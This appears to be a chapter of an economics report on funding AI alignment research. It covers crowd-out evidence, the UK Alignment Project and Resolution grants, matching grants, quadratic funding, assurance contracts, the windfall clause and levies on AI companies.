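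Alignment funders, like the people in the experiments, can find out what others give, because there are few of them, they employ professional staff, and they can ask applicants who else is paying. We should therefore expect a large foundation to respond to other grants more than a radio listener does. It may give less or more, depending on what it learns from those grants. For example, a government grant can show that experts have checked a project, and a funder with too few staff to check it may then give more.

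### Private money and government budgets

Nearly all of this research is about whether government funding displaces private donations. Philanthropists spend more than governments on alignment, so it matters more there whether donations displace government funding. Garth Heutel (2014) tested both directions with the tax returns of American nonprofits. Government grants increased private donations, which Heutel attributed to donors treating a grant as a sign of the nonprofit's quality. Private donations seemed to reduce government grants somewhat, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

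The most worrying evidence comes from foreign aid for health. Lu and colleagues (2010) studied developing countries between 1995 and 2006, and estimated that each dollar of health aid given to a government reduced that government's own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Aid to nongovernmental organisations increased government health spending. In a reanalysis, Batniji and Bendavid (2012) argued that the finding of displacement depended on unreliable data and a few outliers. Most of this aid came from other governments rather than charities, but either source gives a ministry the same incentive to move its own money elsewhere.

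In medical research, large charities and large public budgets have coexisted for decades. Fiona Murray (2013) calculated that philanthropy supplies almost 30% of annual research funds at leading American universities, and found that donors often favour fields that already receive plenty of federal money. In England, charity grants crowd in some government spending by rule, because the Charity Research Support Fund gives universities public money towards the overheads of research that charities sponsor.

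Patients' groups have also used private money to get public money. Hegde and Sampat (2015) found that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more on a rare disease after advocacy groups lobbied for it, and that Congress helped steer the funds. Mary Lasker, who helped rebuild the American Cancer Society in the 1940s, spent decades pressing Congress to expand the NIH. The agency's budget grew from a few million dollars a year at the end of the Second World War to more than $1 billion by the late 1960s. Many other things contributed to that growth, but the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rich charity makes politicians lose interest.

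These cases suggest that philanthropy is less likely to displace government money when donors also campaign for public funding. They do not show what happens when donors fund research without campaigning, and nobody can observe the programmes that governments would have funded if donors had not.

### Public research money and company research

Public research could also lead companies to spend less on their own. David, Hall and Toole (2000) reviewed 35 years of studies and found that 11 of 33 reported such substitution. It appeared in 9 of the 19 studies of individual firms or business units, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. One possible reason is that a subsidised firm replaces some of its own spending while other firms learn from the research and spend more.

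Later studies tried harder to separate cause from coincidence. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) used quirks in how the NIH ranks grant applications, which give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million for an area led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by private companies. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence spending, which governments usually make for military reasons. They found that a 10% rise in publicly funded research in an industry raised its privately funded research by roughly 5%.

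Sussex and colleagues (2016) estimated that an extra pound of government and charity funding for medical research in the United Kingdom eventually leads companies to spend about another pound of their own. This supports some optimism about alignment, because a university discovery often has to pass through a company before anybody can use it. But drug companies invest after a discovery because they can patent and sell the result. Labs have that incentive only for alignment research whose results customers notice, so public money should attract more company spending to that research than to the rest.

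Most research spending goes on salaries, and new scientists take years to train. Austan Goolsbee (1998) found that higher federal research spending raised scientists' wages, and concluded that ordinary estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Company research budgets can therefore rise alongside public ones partly because both pay more for the same scientists.

### The Alignment Project

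The UK-led Alignment Project is the best example of funders paying for research together instead of reacting separately to each other's spending. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that it began in July 2025 as a £15 million fund, with Amazon providing cloud credits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had brought the total to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up almost half of the increase.

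The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of £450,000 each. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's money paid for more projects that reviewers had already approved and did not change how the fund chose projects. At the average cost, OpenAI's gift would cover about 12 of the 60.

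Within the fund, there is no sign of crowd-out, since the original backers did not visibly withdraw when OpenAI joined. The government's reviewers had read 800 proposals, so OpenAI did not have to run its own competition. That is probably a kind of crowd-in, because a company with few grantmakers can give money more easily when someone else has reviewed the proposals.

It is less clear whether the fund displaced spending elsewhere, because any partner could have cut its other grants to contribute. OpenAI presents its gift as an addition to its internal work, and gives a plausible reason why the two are poor substitutes. Its own researchers have the newest models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. By the logic of the neutrality theorem, funders displace each other less when they buy different things. But nobody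 outside OpenAI can check that the gift was additional without seeing its internal budget.

In February the UK government promised that the second round would open in the summer of 2026, and in March the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still said it was expected then. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

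Between March and August, several of the institute's alignment researchers left to start Resolution, and Coefficient Giving awarded it $160 million. This private money may have made the government's second round seem unnecessary, but the institute has not given that reason, and the timing is equally consistent with a shortage of staff or a change in priorities. The government was still willing to fund other work on AI risks. In October it put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models.

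### The National Science Foundation's programme

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, took the less common step of recommending $5 million for a government agency, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), to pass on to researchers looking for ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* invited proposals in February 2023, with deadlines that May and in January 2024. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists a planned budget of $20 million and no requirement for universities to add money of their own. One set of awards, announced in June 2024, gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to Cooper (2024).

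How much research the gift added depends on what the agency would have done without it.

| What NSF would have spent without the gift | Research added by the $5 million |
|---|---|
| $20 million | None |
| $15 million | $5 million |
| Nothing | $20 million |

In the first case, the philanthropist saved the agency $5 million. In the second, the agency had already decided on its own budget and the gift enlarged it. In the third, each donated dollar brought in three from the government. Only people who took part in the negotiations know which is closest to the truth. But an agency about to run the same programme alone would hardly bother to design it with an outside partner, so the first case, full displacement, is the least likely.

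NSF also does not seem to have carried on the programme after the first gift ran out, as a donor might have hoped. It has archived the programme and did not make the partnership a permanent line in its budget, though it may support similar research under other names. The $15 million of public money that the gift may have brought in was therefore a one-time addition.

### Resolution and the UK institute

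Coefficient's chief executive called the July 2026 grant to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on how well the organisation recruits and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

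The grant probably displaced little money from other philanthropists at first, since Coefficient was the only funder. Later, it could reduce or increase other donations. Resolution sought $100 million to $150 million and got more than that from a single source, so it has less need to ask anyone else. Andreoni and Payne's charities lost donations because they did less fundraising. But Resolution plans to seek larger sums from several funders once it has results to show, and a successful start could attract donors who would not have backed an untested group. Part of the base is for grants to other researchers.

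The more serious question is whether a new organisation adds researchers to the field. Resolution's founders set out to combine theory with automated research, in which AI systems try out proofs and experiments under human direction. Three of the seven came from the UK institute: Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and two members of its Alignment Team. The other four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More of the institute's alignment researchers joined them, according to Resolution. All seven founders already worked on alignment, so Resolution initially added no researchers to the field.

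The availability of philanthropic money probably helped to draw staff from the institute, although the $160 million grant came too late to persuade the founders. Resolution launched in June with its founding team in place, a month before the grant became public. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for returning to California, announced plans for a new nonprofit, and offered to stay on as an adviser to the institute. But the founders knew that philanthropists were looking for large projects, and it is hard to believe that they would have planned an organisation of 40 to 80 people without that prospect.

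The field's gain will depend on where later hires come from and who fills the jobs they leave. Suppose that Resolution grows to 60 staff, 20 of them from other alignment jobs, and that their old employers fill half of those posts with newcomers to the field. Displacement would then reduce the field's gain from 60 people to 50. If 50 of the 60 came from alignment jobs and employers again filled half the posts with newcomers, the gain would be 35. (The 60 is the middle of the organisation's target range, and the other figures are invented.) Researchers who move from an institute with many duties to one with more computing power may also get more done, which a headcount doesn't measure.

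Resolution concedes that money is already hard to spend because there is a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new groups, and that Resolution may make this shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need close supervision, so it won't train many replacements. Its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though below what the labs offer in shares. Goolsbee's effect would occur on a small scale if other alignment groups had to raise salaries by 10% to keep their staff. If salaries were half of the roughly $500 million that funders committed to alignment in 2026, the same research would then cost $25 million more a year.

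The UK institute may have lost grantmaking expertise as well as research time, because the people who left included members of the Alignment Team, which distributed government money through the Alignment Project. If their departure stopped the second round, a private grant displaced about $36 million of pooled funding without any minister deciding that philanthropy had made public money unnecessary. For comparison, $160 million spread over three years would be about $53 million a year. The sequence of events fits this explanation, but no evidence confirms it, and the institute could eventually hire others to run a new round.

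### Pressure on governments

Philanthropy can also change what voters and officials demand. A minister who hears that donors are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on alignment may conclude that the problem is being handled. Governments spend little on alignment today, but the loss of public funding could be much larger than that, because it would include the large public programme they might otherwise have built. This resembles the thermostat argument about safety work, except that the reassurance comes from donors' spending rather than from a year without accidents.

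There is little sign of displacement so far in Britain. On 30 November 2026, four months after a record private grant to alignment research, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The AI Security Institute had said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But a politician can be alarmed about AI without wanting to pay for research, and a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before Burnham spoke probably drew more attention to the issue than any grant could have diverted from it.

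Moving experts out of government both weakens and strengthens this kind of pressure. Irving describes many times when technical work inside the institute informed policy, starting with a request in the first few days to check the wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. A nonprofit in California will get fewer such requests. But Resolution says it is independent partly because it "might need to yell" if it finds only evidence that alignment is difficult, and civil servants can't easily do that. Its founders could end up pressing governments to spend more, as Lasker did, and arguing in public instead of quietly influencing officials.

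### What a credible test would need

To measure displacement, researchers have to know what the other funders would have done. They could estimate this from the Alignment Project, which rejected 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. Proposals near the cut-off were probably similar in quality, so researchers could compare how often the rejected and funded ones found money elsewhere. If the rejected projects were much more likely to find another funder for the same work, the Alignment Project had been displacing that funder's money.

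The sample is barely large enough. Suppose 30% of the rejected projects and 10% of the successful ones found other funding. The 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and comparing only the projects closest to the cut-off would widen that margin. The test would also miss a chain of displacement, in which another funder funds a rejected project instead of one that never applied to the Alignment Project. To solve both problems, several funders would have to publish their shortlists, including the rejections, in a common format.

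Sudden changes in philanthropic wealth might show how governments respond to changes in private funding. The rise in Anthropic's value is hard to use as a test because news of powerful AI can raise share prices and alarm governments at the same time, so public and private funding could increase together without either causing the other. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022 is better in that respect, because AI did not cause it. Researchers could look at which of the affected AI safety groups other funders rescued, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which gave every funder a new reason to take an interest in AI safety.

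Budgets don't show whether a grant merely moves researchers from one employer to another. A study of Resolution would need to record each employee's previous job, how long that job stayed vacant, and where the replacement came from. It would also need to compare salaries across the field before and after the grant, because extra spending adds no research if it all goes to higher pay. Employers already hold most of these records, and Coefficient could make sharing them a condition of its larger grants.

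Lost political pressure is the hardest to measure, since each country has only one government and a grant to a nonprofit in Berkeley may influence several governments. Researchers could compare public alignment budgets in countries where philanthropists are active with budgets in countries where they are not, before and after a large increase in giving. But perhaps only a dozen governments fund this research, so one change of minister could affect the results more than the increase in giving.

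## Matching grants and assurance contracts

An outright grant to alignment research gives other funders a reason to cut back, because the money arrives whatever they do. A funder can avoid this with a matching grant or an assurance contract, which make its money depend on what others give but leave them free to give nothing. A matching grant is a promise to add a set amount for every dollar that others give. An assurance contract is a pledge that the organiser collects only if total pledges reach a stated threshold.

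### A match of 4 to 1

Without a match, a party in the five-party example stops giving when 1/√G falls to 1. If an outsider adds m dollars for every dollar a party gives, each dollar given raises the total by 1 + m. The party then keeps giving until (1 + m)/√G falls to 1, which happens at √G = 1 + m. To reach the optimum of G = 25, where √G = 5, the outsider must match gifts 4 to 1.

| Match for each dollar given | Gifts from the five parties | Outsider pays | Total with the match | Total if the outsider gave the same sum outright |
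|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20 |

At every ratio, the match beats an outright grant of the same size, because the grant displaces the parties' gifts and the match increases them. The match is still expensive, since at 4 to 1 the outsider pays $20 million and the parties raise their own gifts by only $4 million.

A government could fund that $20 million match by taxing each of the five parties $4 million. Each party would then pay $5 million in total and gain $5 million, as at the optimum, but most of the payment would be compulsory. Asking the parties to donate to a matching pool would not work, because the pool is itself a public good and each party would leave the others to fund it.

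The economist Joel Guttman showed in 1978 that the parties may not need an outsider if they can make binding promises. Suppose each of the five promises to add a dollar for every dollar any other party gives. One party's dollar then brings in four more, and the total rises to 25, with each party paying 5. A party gains nothing by promising less. Its own dollar would still bring in four from the others, so it would still want a total of 25 and would give enough to reach it, still paying 5.

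A fixed ratio works badly when the parties value the research differently. If one enthusiast values it at 3 and the others at 0.5, under a 4-to-1 match the enthusiast gives until total funding G reaches 225. That is nine times the optimum, and the outsider owes 180 of it. The right match here is only 67 cents on the dollar. A funder therefore has to know how much the keenest contributor values the research, or cap the match.

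### What happened when charities offered a match

If the example is right, a 1 to 1 match will double what people give, and higher ratios will raise it further. Karlan and List tested this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007) on 50,083 past donors to an American civil liberties group. Everyone received the same four-page letter, except that two thirds of the letters also included an offer to match every dollar given with one, two or three more.

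| Match offered | Gifts per letter | Match paid per letter | Extra gifts for each dollar of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.81 | none | none |
| 1 to 1 | $0.94 | $0.94 | 13 cents |
| 2 to 1 | $1.03 | $2.05 | 10 cents |
| 3 to 1 | $0.94 | $2.81 | 4 cents |

The offer of a match raised the amount given per letter by 19%, because more people gave (2.2% instead of 1.8%) while the average gift stayed about the same. The differences between the three ratios were too small to distinguish from chance, so the donors who promised three dollars instead of one paid three times as much for the same response. In states that had voted for George W. Bush, the match raised the amount given per letter by 55%, and in the other states it made little difference.

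Even the 19% may be more than other charities should expect. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) tested matching in letters to nearly 20,000 past donors of a charity and found only weak evidence that it helped. A match below 1 to 1 could reduce giving when the letter suggested a gift as high as $75.

Letters that offer a match also reveal that a large donor supports the charity, which may itself encourage people to give. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) separated the two effects. The Bavarian State Opera asked 14,000 ticket buyers to support a music project for disadvantaged children. Some letters did not mention a large donor, some said that a donor had already committed €60,000, and others offered the same €60,000 as a match.

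| What the letter offered | Average gift | Average received, with the match |
|---|---|---|
| No large donor mentioned | €74 | €74 |
| €60,000 already committed | €132 | €132 |
| 50 cents for every euro | €101 | €151 |
| One euro for every euro | €92 | €185 |

The announcement alone nearly doubled the average gift. Adding a match lowered it, because people let the donor's money replace part of their own. The share of people who gave was between 3.5% and 4.2% in every group, and the differences were not statistically significant. The opera would have received the €60,000 in any case, so its best option was to announce the gift without matching donations. If the large donor had been willing to give only as a match, a match would have been much better than no gift.

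Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, also raised more by announcing a gift than by offering it as a match, in a smaller test with 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club in British Columbia. Letters announcing a gift of $2,500 towards a $5,000 school programme raised $1,620. Letters that offered the $2,500 as a match raised $1,235, less than the $1,375 raised by letters that mentioned no gift. Only 30 to 37 people gave in each group, so the gap between announcing and matching could be chance.

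It is surprising that announcing a large gift encourages others to give, since outside money displaces gifts in the five-party example. The most likely explanation is that people take a large gift as a sign that the project is good. Rondeau and List's laboratory experiment supports this. Students who knew exactly what the shared project would pay them gave slightly less after hearing that someone else had already contributed.

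If so, announcements should work best on alignment donors who cannot judge the research themselves. An engineer who has just become rich from Anthropic shares may learn a lot from hearing that Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution. A foundation with its own technical staff would learn less and might conclude that Resolution needs no more money.

Matching can still be useful. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, on Steffen Huck's website, reports that a match raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where poorer donors were much more sensitive to price. It also suggests matching only gifts above a threshold, such as slightly more than the donor's previous gift. A match may also be a better use of public money than a tax refund on donations. Clochard, Imai and colleagues combined many experiments and found that a 1% cut in the price of giving raised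 donations by 2.44% when offered as a match but only 0.73% as a rebate. The difference was smaller outside the laboratory.

These donors were all members of the public giving modest sums. Large alignment funders can negotiate with each other, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

### When the match is illusory

Suppose a philanthropist has already decided to give an alignment group $1 million and then advertises the money as a match. A donor who sends $100 expects the group to gain $200, but it gains only $100 because it would have received the million anyway. GiveWell has warned donors about such matches for years, and Karlan and List noted that some people who received their letters may have suspected that the match was of this kind.

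The match is more useful if the philanthropist would otherwise have given the million to a different alignment group. A $100 donation then moves $100 of the philanthropist's money from that group to the matched one, which helps only if the matched group is better. The field as a whole gains $200 only if the unclaimed money would have gone outside the field.

A cap can also make a match irrelevant. If a funder will match up to $1 million and donors are going to give $3 million anyway, another $100 brings in no matching money.

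The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made matching pledges to several AI safety groups. One of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to raise $6 million in December 2025, and the fund promised to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar. Donors who were confident that others would give at least $1.6 million had no reason to factor in the match. For anyone less confident, its value depended on what the fund would otherwise do with the money. Most of the fund's grants concern extinction risk from AI, so unclaimed dollars would probably have gone to similar groups. The match should therefore have mattered to a donor who thought the institute much better than those groups, but not to one who cared only about total AI safety spending.

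Such pledges can still be useful to the funder. Andreoni and Payne found that charities lose donations after a grant mainly because they stop asking for them. A group that can collect its grant only by raising money elsewhere has to keep asking. The funder also learns whether anyone else thinks the group deserves support.

Anthropic's match of its employees' stock donations is more likely to add money that charities would not otherwise have received, because the company would probably have kept the shares. But employees choose the charities, so only part of that money goes to alignment research.

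### Quadratic funding

In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019), Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a match that depends on how many people give as well as how much. If n people give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

A central pool pays the difference between F and the gifts. Three projects that each attract $100 can therefore receive very different amounts.

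| Gifts | Project receives | Pool pays |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Four people give $25 each | $400 | $300 |
| 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The formula rewards broad support because voluntary payers most neglect goods that many people each value a little. In the five-party example, a party's benefit is 2√F, which is twice the sum of the square roots of the gifts. A party's own gift of c therefore adds 2√c to its benefit, whatever the others give, and it gives until c = 1. The five gifts total 5 and the pool adds 20, which brings funding to the optimum of 25.

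Unlike a fixed match, quadratic funding still reaches the optimum when the parties' valuations differ. The enthusiast with a valuation of 3 gives 9, and the other four give 0.25 each. The square roots of their contributions add up to 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, so the total funding is again 5² = 25. The pool pays the remaining 15, and the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's valuation.

Quadratic funding is vulnerable to fraud and collusion. A person who spreads $100 over 100 false names turns it into $10,000. Identity checks prevent this, but they don't stop real people from agreeing to support each other's projects. Ten researchers who each put $100 into a shared project would receive $10,000 for their $1,000, and they would look just like ten researchers who admire the work. Collusion would be a serious problem in alignment research, because the people best able to judge projects often know one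 another and apply to the same funders.

The matching pool can also run out, so organisers usually scale the payments down to fit their budget. This weakens the incentive that made the result optimal. Quadratic funding is better suited to dividing a donor's money among many small projects than to closing a large gap in funding.

### A threshold of 25

An assurance contract needs no matching money. Suppose an organiser asks each of the five parties to pledge 5, and collects only if the pledges reach 25. If they fall short, nobody pays and the parties go back to the voluntary equilibrium, in which each gains 1.8.

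| What the other four do | Net gain from pledging | Net gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | 5 | 1.8 |
| At least one refuses | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A party can't lose by pledging, and it gains 3.2 if the others pledge too. A party can no longer free-ride, because if it refuses, the agreement fails and the others contribute nothing for it to benefit from.

This depends on every pledge being necessary. If the threshold is 20 instead of 25, the organiser needs only four of the five.

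| What the other four do | Net gain from pledging | Net gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | 5 | 8.94 |
| Exactly three pledge | 3.94 | 1.8 |
| Fewer than three pledge | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Now each party would like to be the one left out. If all five weigh the odds the same way, each pledges with about 68% probability, and the contract succeeds only half the time. The problem is worse with thousands of potential donors, since almost none of them will think their own pledge decides the result.

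If the agreement requires everybody to take part, anyone can block it. A party with a valuation of 0.5 gets a benefit of 5 from a total of 25, so it would gain nothing by pledging 5. It does better to refuse and let the enthusiast spend 9, which is worth 3 to it. The organiser could ask the enthusiast for more and the others for less, but would first have to learn what each is willing to pay.

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) describes a scheme in which contributors choose their own amounts. If the contributions reach the cost, the organiser provides the good, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. When everyone knows what the good is worth to each contributor, the theory predicts that they will give exactly enough to pay for it. But many ways of dividing the cost fit that prediction, and every contributor prefers one in which the others pay more.

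The Sierra Club letters were contracts of this kind, since they promised refunds if the campaign missed its target. All four groups missed it, and the most successful raised $1,620 of the $2,500 still needed. Rondeau and List's students, who played in groups of six with $12 per student, did better. They needed $7.50 per person to reach the highest threshold without help and gave $7.53 on average, so a slightly less generous group would have failed. Unlike Sierra Club supporters and alignment donors, the students also knew how much they would earn if their group succeeded.

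### Paying people whose pledge fails

An ordinary assurance contract can fail because everybody expects it to. Someone who thinks the others will refuse neither gains nor loses by pledging, and so may not bother. In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign misses its target.

Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the threshold is again 25. A party that pledges gains 5 if all the others do, and 2.3 instead of 1.8 if any refuses. Pledging is now strictly better in both cases, so all five pledge and the organiser pays no bonuses. The organiser could profit by asking each party for 5.2 and keeping the extra 1 as payment for the risk.

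The organiser could lose money if they have misjudged how much people care, because one refusal would leave them owing bonuses totalling 2 to the other four. The bonus also doesn't solve the problem of the unneeded fifth party. With a threshold of 20, it gives people a reason to pledge when the campaign looks hopeless, but each party still gains more by refusing when four others have pledged.

Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested the idea in the laboratory in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021). Bonuses raised the rate of successful campaigns by 50% or more in some comparisons. Paying them only to people who pledged early worked as well as paying everyone and cost less. Cason and his colleagues also found that the scheme could pay for itself, even after counting the bonuses from failed campaigns. Their subjects played for small sums with known rewards,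 so the result is better evidence that bonuses help people coordinate than that bonuses would persuade a sceptical donor.

A philanthropist could offer such a bonus for a large shared alignment project, such as a computing cluster for independent researchers. Promising $2 million in bonuses to secure $100 million in pledges would be cheap, but the philanthropist would have to be willing to lose the $2 million if the other funders did not want the cluster.

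### Joint research paid for by the labs

Labs could use an assurance contract to pay for research that all of them want. The AI Safety Fund raised only about $10 million from four companies and four philanthropic donors. An organiser could instead ask each of the four companies for $50 million and collect nothing unless all four agreed. No company would then risk paying for research that its rivals used for free.

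A trustee could easily enforce the condition by holding the money until the last company paid. It would be harder to establish whether the money was new, because a lab could find its $50 million by cutting its own alignment team, and only someone who could see its budget would know.

A lab could make a similar promise about its own work, such as giving 20% of its computing power to safety research if every rival does the same. But it can't hand over four years of future computing to a trustee. The wording of the promise also matters a lot. Even the team that was supposed to receive the compute under OpenAI's Superalignment pledge did not know what 20% meant.

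### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate much of any extraordinarily large profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that it could also make a race between developers safer, because a firm that will give away most of the profit from winning has less reason to neglect safety in order to win.

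They start from the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, the degree to which firms mind losing to a rival. Under the clause, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Firms also mind a little when the money goes to charity instead of to themselves, by an amount d between 0 (as good as keeping it) and 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity e then shrinks to

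e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and d is 0.2, all invented figures. The prize is worth 1 to a firm that wins it safely and keeps it.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Each rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

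The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by promising to give away about two thirds of the prize, because without the promise the race would probably end in disaster and the leader would get nothing. It does best with the smallest pledge that achieves full safety. In this example, the leader would sign some version of the clause as long as d was below about 0.7. Bova and colleagues find that firms will sign for a wider range of causes when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safer.

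Bova and colleagues make the clause an assurance contract, citing Bagnoli and Lipman as well as Tabarrok. It takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up its winnings while a rival keeps the right to everything. But a single refusal, from a Chinese lab or a new company for example, can block an agreement among all the others. If the clause took effect anyway, the firm that refused would be racing for the whole prize against rivals racing for a third of it.

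Enforcing the clause could be difficult too. Auditors can measure profits much more easily than safety, but a firm that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore a court. Bova and colleagues discuss this problem, though they point out that firms would have a strong incentive to solve it in advance.

The model also assumes that a firm can divide the prize and give it away. That is true of profits, but it may not be true of the influence that comes from building the most powerful technology in the world. A founder who cares more about influence than money could donate every dollar of profit and still want to win just as much. The clause is therefore most promising for firms that answer to ordinary shareholders, which are also the firms most likely to object to giving the profits away.

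### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 would place conditions on capability itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition drives progress and prevents concentrations of power, so the aim is to limit the race rather than end it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

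OpenAI argues that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid being left behind. An assurance contract solves this problem because it binds each lab only when its rivals are bound too. But the proposal so far lacks the terms such a contract needs. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that didn't comply.

An earlier version by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was even looser. He suggested that labs individually adopt common limits, each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A lab that adopted such a limit alone would bear the whole burden of caution, like a party that paid its 5 without waiting to see whether the pledges reached 25.

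### Choosing something to measure

A condition binds only if the parties can tell whether it has been met. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Labs already compute it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so reporting it would take little extra work.

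Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to setting a limit on perplexity. Perplexity does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game. A limit on it would push labs to do more reinforcement learning instead, so a lab could keep its promise while its models became more dangerous.

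A direct test of dangerous abilities would avoid that loophole, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A treaty between labs could therefore fail because two honest evaluators disagreed about whether a model had exceeded the agreed limit.

Inputs such as chips and staff time may be easier to check than abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a lab divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. The first measure is close to what a conditional pledge on safety spending would need, but the labs would still have to agree on which experiments count as safety research.

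### Trusting what a rival reports

Evidence that would convince a rival may also help that rival catch up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually good access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered.

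An agreement between labs could work the same way. Each lab would show its records to an evaluator, who would tell the others only whether that lab had met the condition. They would have to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence. That is harder when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. A simpler condition requires less judgment, so "no training run above this amount of computing power before June" is a better clause than "no training run without adequate safeguards", though it is a less accurate measure of danger.

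The reports would also have to arrive quickly. A donor whose pledge fails gets the money back, but a lab that waited six months while a rival secretly trained a stronger model can't recover that time. Yearly checks would come too late, so the labs would need continuous monitoring of large training runs or evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but an agreement would need the same arrangement at every lab.

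Each lab could leave a deposit with a trustee and lose it if it broke the agreement. By Gan's numbers, a six-week delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize by about two percentage points. If the prize were worth $1 trillion (an invented figure), avoiding the delay by cheating would be worth about $20 billion. The deposit would have to be larger than that to deter a lab that was certain to be caught, and larger than $40 billion if the chance of being caught were only half. A company valued at $1.5 trillion could deposit that much in shares, but a smaller competitor might be unable to, and if the agreement required every lab to sign, the others would then not be bound by it.

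## Levies, taxes and required spending shares

A lab can refuse to sign an assurance contract, but a government can require it to pay. The government could charge AI companies and spend the money on alignment research, order them to do a set amount of it themselves, or make them buy cover from an insurer that has its own reasons to fund research. Companies may respond by relabelling ordinary work as safety research, steering the money towards projects that suit them, or moving abroad.

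### A tax to reduce harm and a levy to raise money

A corrective tax is meant to reduce a harmful activity. Its rate should equal the damage that one more unit of the activity does to other people, a rule that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A levy is meant to raise money for a shared purpose such as research, so its rate should be the budget for that purpose divided by the value of whatever the government taxes.

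The two rates can be far apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI companies spend $500 billion a year on computing and would spend the same total, including tax, at any tax rate. If each dollar of computing did 30 cents of expected damage to outsiders, the right corrective tax would be 30%. Companies would then buy about $385 billion of computing, and the government would collect about $115 billion. If the best research budget were $10 billion, a levy of about 2% would pay for it and would hardly change how much computing the companies bought.

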